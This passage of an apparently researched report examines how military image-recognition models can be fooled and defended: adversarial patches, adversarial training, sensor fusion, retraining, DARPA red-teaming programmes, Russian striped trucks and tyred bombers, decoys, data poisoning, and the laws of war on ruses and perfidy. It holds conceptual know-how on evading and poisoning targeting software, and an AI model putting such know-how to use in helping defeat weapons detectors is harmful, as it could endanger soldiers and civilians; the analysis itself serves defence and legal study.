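Larger and more opaque patterns hid vehicles better but were easier to spot, so on average the attacker gained nothing. The exceptions were two black-and-white patterns that the patch detector had not been trained on. The first was the best of all 24 at hiding vehicles, and the patch detector nearly always missed it. Van Etten thinks this is because the ten training patterns were in colour, but two of the ten have "gray" in their names, so that may not be the full explanation. Size and opacity don't explain it, since another pattern with the same settings as the first scored 0.80.

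Apart from those two, the patch detector did about as well on unfamiliar patterns as on those from its training, averaging 0.73 against 0.75. But the same software had produced all the patterns from the same images. An opponent who knows about the patch detector can look for a pattern that lowers both detectors' scores. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers could also develop new patches against an earlier defence of this kind. The patch detector also can't help with an orchard or a row of trailers, which contain no pattern for it to find.

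### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with correct labels, to the training set. At each step, the computer first finds the alteration that harms the current model most and then adjusts the model to resist it:

minimise over θ the value of: max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The method directly targets the weakness that an attacker would use, but Wang and colleagues report that it can lower accuracy on clean images by up to 20 percent, and that one version for detectors cut mAP on clean images by 36 percent. Another version requires training a model from scratch on a large dataset, which an army with a few hundred pictures of a launcher doesn't have.

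The protection also tends to be narrow. A model trained to resist faint changes across the whole image has had no training on a large pattern beside a truck. Woo and Lee recommend training on patches in realistic positions, on vehicles and around them, because the two placements interfere with different features. RAND tested its retrained radar detector only on the reflector arrangement used in training, but an opponent would try a different one.

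Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. DetectorGuard compares an ordinary detector's boxes with the output of a classifier built to resist patches, and raises an alarm when the classifier finds an object that no box accounts for. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that DetectorGuard was the first provable defence against patches that hide objects, and that it reduced performance on clean images by less than 1 percent. The guarantee covers only certain objects in an image and patches that stay within set limits, so it doesn't apply if an opponent rearranges the whole scene.

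### Using several image scales

Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging and shrinking each image before detection and keeping separate models for different scales, because a small change in a patch's size can cancel its effect. A patch might fool one model but would be very unlikely to fool them all, and if the models disagreed, the software would call in an analyst. They report no test of the complete arrangement.

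If the army accepts a detection from any one of three models, it will also get the false alarms from all three. The opponent can respond with a pattern that works across a range of sizes, though it would probably be weaker at each size.

For an army that can't afford several models, Zhang and colleagues recommend one that recognises targets at the smallest possible scale, which would force the opponent to build enormous patches. This could make the background problem worse, because the fewer pixels a target covers, the more a model can gain by using the target's surroundings. The detector might then resist patches but miss trucks parked in an orchard.

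### Combining camera, radar and signals

A printed patch can hide a launcher from a camera but not from a radar or a radio receiver. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining all three sensors, but warn against using a majority vote to do so.

Suppose each sensor misses 10 percent of launchers and raises a false alarm at 1 percent of empty places, and their errors are independent. In the last column, the opponent has defeated two of the three sensors, for example by covering the launcher with a pattern and keeping its crew off the radio.

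| Rule | Launchers missed | False alarms per 10,000 empty places | Launchers missed with two sensors defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 3 | 100% |
| Any one is enough | 0.1% | 297 | 10% |

The vote works very well against independent errors but doesn't help once two sensors fail together. Accepting any single detection is much harder to defeat, but it produces about a hundred times as many false alarms, and an opponent with decoys could cause even more.

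Two sensors can fail together without an attack. Zhang and colleagues cite the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car carried a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zhang and colleagues read the official investigation as showing that two of the three failed to recognise her correctly, so a majority vote would have overruled the one that was right.

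Uber's software, however, relied on individual sensors as their detections came in and apparently did not take a vote among them. Its more obvious fault was that it discarded the record of the woman's movements each time it changed its classification of her, which it did at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. As a result, it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and the investigators reported that this would have prevented the collision.

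Zhang and colleagues conclude that a military system should keep a running list of objects and match each new detection to one of them, whatever its label. Suppose the sensors have the error rates above and the odds that a certain spot holds a launcher start at 1 to 100. A radar detection multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.01, or 90. The camera later passes over and finds nothing because a pattern hides the launcher, which multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.99, or about 0.10. The next day a receiver picks up a matching radio signal from the same spot, which multiplies them by 90 again. The odds are now about 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent, although no two sensors detected the launcher at the same time.

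Tracking has its own weaknesses. If a launcher and a lorry enter the same tunnel and leave in the opposite order, the software may attach each one's history to the other. A satellite that passes once a day can't follow a moving truck. Signals can also be easy to deny or distort. In RAND's tests, the accuracy of a program that recognised Mandarin speakers fell from 82 percent on normal recordings to 32 percent on recordings with a reduced sampling rate.

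### Retraining quickly and keeping secrets

Zhang and colleagues expect any defence to fail eventually. They compare this with radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to jam the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever noticed a failure and replaced the equipment first. For an AI system, they estimate that developing a fix would take days to weeks, installing new software would take hours, and training personnel would take weeks. How long it takes to notice the attack depends largely on luck and on how often somebody checks.

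Fast retraining works best against attacks that are slow to change. An opponent won't keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the model learns to recognise it within days. Retraining helps less when the opponent can adapt quickly, for example by moving a truck from an orchard to a quarry in an afternoon. Retraining on fresh images from the front also gives the opponent some influence over the training data, and a developer in a hurry has less time to inspect the images.

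Zhang and colleagues put model parameters and training data first among the things to protect, but secrecy made little difference in their own test. They also tried keeping spare models in case an opponent stole the one in use. Each spare needs its own share of the training data, which makes all the models weaker. Under attack by someone with no knowledge of the model, three models each trained on a third of the data got 10 to 12 percent of images right, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all of it. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent.

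### What the Pentagon is testing

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) looked for defences that work against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, existing defences tend to work only against particular attacks. GARD researchers released Armory, a platform for testing defences, and a dataset of physical patch attacks on detectors. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, March 2024) reported that DARPA had handed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which has since been ordered to oversee Maven.

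A newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to test complete systems under field conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that attacks the army's own systems as an opponent would. After four months of planning, the team spends nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles and then repeats the exercises with drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an opponent could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

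That description includes scene manipulation, at least in principle. But SABER tests autonomous vehicles and drones, so its results may not apply to software that searches satellite images for an analyst. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, still says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

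### What a reviewer never sees

In the system that Zhang and colleagues imagine, people review only what the software flags. They can reject decoys and correct wrong labels, but they never see a launcher that the model misses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the defender at a disadvantage and want people to monitor the software for patterns of failure.

Random spot checks are one way to discover that a model is missing targets. Suppose a day's images divide into 100,000 tiles, 20 of which contain a launcher that the model has missed, and analysts examine a random 1 percent of them regardless of the model's output. The chance of finding at least one launcher is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent a day, so the army would discover the problem after five or six days on average. With only two hidden launchers, it would take about 50 days. At 20 seconds a tile, the checks would take an analyst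 five and a half hours a day.

The army can improve those odds by choosing which tiles to review. Analysts could start with tiles where another sensor detected something, where models at different scales disagree, or where a box scored just below the threshold. A reviewer who opens the right tile has an advantage over the model, because a person can still recognise a launcher that is in an orchard or ringed with coloured panels. The reviewer may do no better than the model if the launcher is under a good camouflage net.

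## Has such manipulation been used in war, and is it lawful?

In late May 2026, pictures began to circulate of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns. The paint was apparently a response to Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. The pictures show that the trucks were painted, but the paint's purpose and effect are harder to establish.

### What the photographs show

Ukrainian channels had published images of a KamAZ truck in a "zebra" pattern, according to a 29 May social media post reproduced in Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026). By 1 June, pictures of Ural trucks had appeared too. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) described two patterns, one of fairly straight stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes, both covering most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.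 Newdick could not tell whether the white paint was applied over black paint or the trucks' usual dark green.

The stated purpose of the stripes comes from pro-Russian bloggers, not the Russian army. One called them an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare specialist at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly" to complicate drone targeting. That is a reasonable inference, since stripes that make a truck easier for people to see would be an odd choice against human observers.

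The bloggers named one drone, the American-made Hornet. RFE/RL reported in June that Ukraine uses it against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report based partly on The Telegraph, says developers trained the Hornet on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. An operator reportedly chooses an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it without further steering. Some experts believe the Hornet can also find and strike targets on its own. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

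The paint could interfere with the drone's search for a target or with its final approach. During the search, software that doesn't recognise a truck won't flag it, and an operator watching several drones at once might miss it. Newdick thinks the paint is meant for the search, while one of the bloggers pointed to the final approach. Paint seems less likely to help in the final approach. By then the operator has chosen the truck and the software only has to keep track of it during the dive, and software can follow a high-contrast object without knowing what it is.

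### Unfamiliar paint instead of a computed pattern

Reporters compared the stripes to the "dazzle" camouflage the Royal Navy adopted in 1917. Dazzle left a ship visible but made its speed and heading hard to judge through a periscope, so that a submarine would aim its torpedo badly. Ukrainian analysts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* object that dazzle worked only for large ships at long range, and that it makes almost no sense against machine vision, which works on other principles. This is a good objection to the historical comparison, but the paint may affect a recognition model in a different way.

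Detectors could learn to recognize Russian vehicles by cues such as forest-green paint and the letter "Z", according to RFE/RL. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that new paint patterns would "certainly have an effect" on a detector's performance if they were missing from its training images. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images.

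Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone computed the Russian patterns to fool a particular model, as the designer of an adversarial patch would. A painter needs no access to the drone's software, and broad stripes over a whole truck should remain visible at a distance or in a blurred image better than the fine detail of a small patch. However, the painter can't predict whether the model will miss the truck, misclassify it or recognise it anyway from its shape.

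The paint also changes the target and leaves the scene alone, so it isn't scene manipulation. This could limit its effect on a model that relies on surroundings. In the earlier invented example, a truck's appearance gave odds of 8 to 1 that it was a truck, and a road nearby multiplied them by 4.75. Suppose that paint cuts the odds from appearance to 0.5 to 1:

- on a road: 0.5 × 4.75 = 2.4 to 1, or 70 percent
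- away from roads: 0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.03 to 1, or 3 percent

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector would still report the painted truck on the road. The shortcut would help the defender here, although an opponent could exploit it by moving the truck. Roads are where Ukraine's drones hunt supply trucks.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues published the closest measurement, using simulated random colour blocks. They showed that unplanned patterns can hide some vehicles, but they did not test stripes or the low angles from which a drone dives.

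De Cubber also gave a reason why military detectors may be easy to disrupt this way. A developer who trains one on military buses, he said, wouldn't want it to label school buses as military. A detector that accepts only close matches to known military vehicles is safer for civilians but more likely to miss a repainted military vehicle.

### Heat, human eyes and new training images

A thermal camera records heat, so it picks up a warm engine whatever colour the bonnet is. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the paint would offer very little protection if they rely mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, was more cautious, saying the paint's effect also depends on how the drone combines its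 cameras and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. Black paint heats up more than white in sunshine, so the stripes might show faintly in a thermal image.

Most combat drones still have a human pilot, according to an Economist article republished in Spanish by Infobae in July 2026, and a pilot is unlikely to mistake a striped truck for anything else. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, says a pilot using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes at all. Newdick concludes that such paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a sensor. The stripes do more harm than good if a person looks at every image, but a conspicuous truck could still go unnoticed if one person supervises several drones and looks mainly at what the software flags.

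Ukraine can also retrain its models. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, but he says a classifier would need thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern. Newdick notes that developers can do some of this training in a digital environment, without waiting for thousands of battlefield pictures. He also suggests that they could teach a drone to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

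Marijan warned that this approach is dangerous because a model trained too hard on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. The drones look for targets on roads that civilian and military vehicles share, so such a false alarm could kill people.

Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was adapting to it, but declined to give details. The Economist reported a Brave1 spokesman's claim that Ukraine was adapting faster. Neither statement includes figures, and Brave1 has an interest in making Ukrainian drones look effective. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes thought them unlikely to affect modern drone software, which is more telling because one might expect a pro-Russian source to claim that they work.

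No public measurement shows whether the stripes worked. According to Vesti.bg, the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but the striped trucks appeared only at the end of that month, and the total doesn't separate painted vehicles from unpainted ones. A picture of a destroyed striped truck would be weak evidence that the stripes failed, because a human pilot may have found it.

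### Tyres on bombers

Russia had altered the appearance of valuable targets before. A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base, roughly 500 kilometres from Ukraine, with car tyres laid across its wings and fuselage. Later pictures showed other aircraft covered in tyres.

Some observers thought the tyres were meant to shield the aircraft from drone explosions. The War Zone, a defence news site, argued that they were more likely meant to confuse missiles that compare camera images with stored images of the target. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which use infrared imaging to find their targets at the end of their flight. Rows of tyres alter an aircraft's outline. Unlike paint, they could also alter its infrared image, because rubber warms and cools differently from a metal wing.

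Two officials at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later used the tyres as an example of why models need fast updates. In mid-2024 Michael Foster, its chief data officer, said in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters* that the "presumed point" of the tyres was to defeat AI that looks for bombers. In September Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer, said at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a "classic unclassified example", according to the transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), but did not name Russia in the passage or cite a test.

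Later reports presented her remark as a stronger claim. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) said in its headline that the US military had confirmed the purpose. Libertad Digital went further, reporting that Central Command officials had confirmed that the tyres confused the vision models in Ukrainian cruise missiles. Moore may have known of results she couldn't discuss, but her public remarks support only a general claim about computer vision and don't show that tyres ever saved a bomber.

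Moore's main concern was speed. If developers need six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres, she said, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. Central Command was therefore looking for software that would let analysts without programming skills build a new model in seven days or less.

### Painted aircraft and other decoys

Russia also painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac near real ones at Engels-2, and someone made the outline of a submarine at a naval base, with a mock sail (the tower on top of the hull). According to The War Zone, these were very likely meant to lure image-matching missiles away from real targets. The silhouettes are closer to scene manipulation than the tyres or the stripes are, because they change the ground around a target rather than the target itself. They could work by giving the missile a second match rather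 than exploiting a learned link between aircraft and their surroundings. No published result shows a missile targeting a painted bomber instead of a real one.

Flat pictures and inflatable decoys may not fool image recognition for long. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that advanced algorithms would immediately discount an inflatable F-35 fighter. He wanted decoys that also imitate a real unit's signals and its "pattern of life", meaning the daily movements of people and vehicles around it. Allvin was describing a goal and reported no trial of such decoys against a recognition model.

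The decoys with the best-documented effects fool radar. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones along with its armed ones and fits the unarmed ones with a Luneburg lens, which returns a strong radar echo and makes a small drone look like an armed one. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that half the drones in these swarms were decoys, each costing under $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand. These decoys can deplete Ukraine's air defences without any image-recognition model making an error.

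Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, wants armies to aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, not just at the enemy commander. He expects a decoy to work best the first time the enemy sees it, before the enemy has trained its software on confirmed fakes, and suggests that even a rejected decoy may waste an analyst's attention. He says the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he observed.

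### Poisoning in wartime

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an army poisoning an opponent's military recognition model. None of the wartime accounts of stripes, tyres or decoys involves tampering with training data. The TrojAI searches also found no coordinated attacks, but they covered public models, not the ones armies use in the field.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning hasn't happened. The victim of a well-hidden backdoor may never notice it, and an army that did find one would have reason to keep it secret. Anyone with a camera or access to satellite images can see stripes and tyres, so public reports will cover evasion more than poisoning even if both occur.

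Russia could still influence Ukrainian training data by choosing which of its vehicles carry stripes. If Ukraine retrains its models on images of striped trucks, Russia could later put the same stripes on wrecks or worthless objects. Nobody has reported Russia doing this.

### Ruses and perfidy

The main treaty rules on deception are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Russia and Ukraine are both parties. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

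Article 37 permits ruses of war, which are acts meant to mislead an opponent without breaking any other rule of the law of war. Its examples are "the use of camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation". Striped trucks, tyres on bombers and painted aircraft clearly belong on that list. The article doesn't limit ruses to those that deceive human eyes, so aiming a ruse at software does not make it unlawful.

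The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the opponent to believe that the law of war protects someone, with the intent to betray that belief. Soldiers commit perfidy if they pretend to surrender and then open fire, or if they pose as civilians to get close enough to shoot.

The law is less clear when a pattern deceives only software. Suppose a pattern causes a drone to label a missile launcher "ambulance", although anyone looking at it would see a launcher. One could argue that this isn't perfidy, because only a person can have confidence to betray. One could also argue that the opposing army trusts its software to spare ambulances, and that the pattern abuses this trust. The treaty does not address software or settle the question. If the launcher's crew used the false label only to avoid being hit, and not to kill or capture anyone,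 the wording of the ban on perfidy probably wouldn't cover it. Painting a red cross on the launcher would still be unlawful, because Article 38 separately forbids improper use of the emblem.

Changing the scene can also endanger civilians. Parking a launcher in an empty orchard puts few of them at risk, but parking it in a working bus depot so that a detector takes it for a bus endangers drivers and passengers. Article 58 requires each side to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Article 51 forbids using civilians to shield a military objective from attack.

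### Who answers for a misled weapon

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty still applies when an army uses a recognition model, so the army can't rely on the label "truck" alone if a person could have checked the image in time.

The duty of the army that misled the model is less clear. In *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, Jonathan Kwik (2024) examines which side should bear an attacker's obligations when one side uses countermeasures against AI. Kwik proposes a test based on foreseeable harm to decide when legal responsibility should pass to the side that used the countermeasure.

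Two invented cases show why foreseeability might matter. In the first, an army paints stripes on its trucks, and an enemy drone that no longer recognises them attacks a farmer's lorry instead. The army only camouflaged its own vehicles and had no particular reason to expect this. In the second, an army deliberately makes enemy drones mistake civilian buses for launchers. That army has in effect chosen what the drones will hit, and it would be odd if the law treated it as uninvolved.

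The objection to shifting responsibility is that an army with a badly tested weapon might then blame its opponent for every mistake. But both sides can have duties at the same time. Under Article 51, violations by one side don't release the other from its obligations to civilians. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, not only during attacks. How far this general duty limits someone who paints a truck or places a decoy is debatable.

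The retraining problem Marijan warns about would be a difficult case under a foreseeability test. If Ukraine trained a drone to target stripes and it struck a van with a striped logo, Russia's paint would be part of the cause. But Ukraine would have chosen the training images and the conditions for a strike, so the duty to check for such errors would fall most naturally on Ukraine.

### What weapons testing must cover

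Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It doesn't specify how to make that determination or how a weapon should perform when an opponent tries to fool it.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in the version issued in January 2023, requires testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. It lists decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain as possible causes of failure, so it covers both evasion and poisoning. A test using only ordinary pictures of trucks would hardly satisfy that requirement. But the directive sets no numerical standard, such as how many paint schemes a drone must recognise or how often it may mistake a civilian vehicle for a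 military one.

The directive also calls for new testing when machine learning changes how a system operates, which could conflict with the fast retraining that Moore wanted. At the same event, the moderator, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that models for Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do. Weekly updates leave little time to test whether a drone retrained to recognise striped trucks will also attack striped vans.

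These requirements apply to weapons, so software that only marks objects in satellite images for an analyst seems to fall outside the directive, even if a commander later orders a strike on what the analyst reports.
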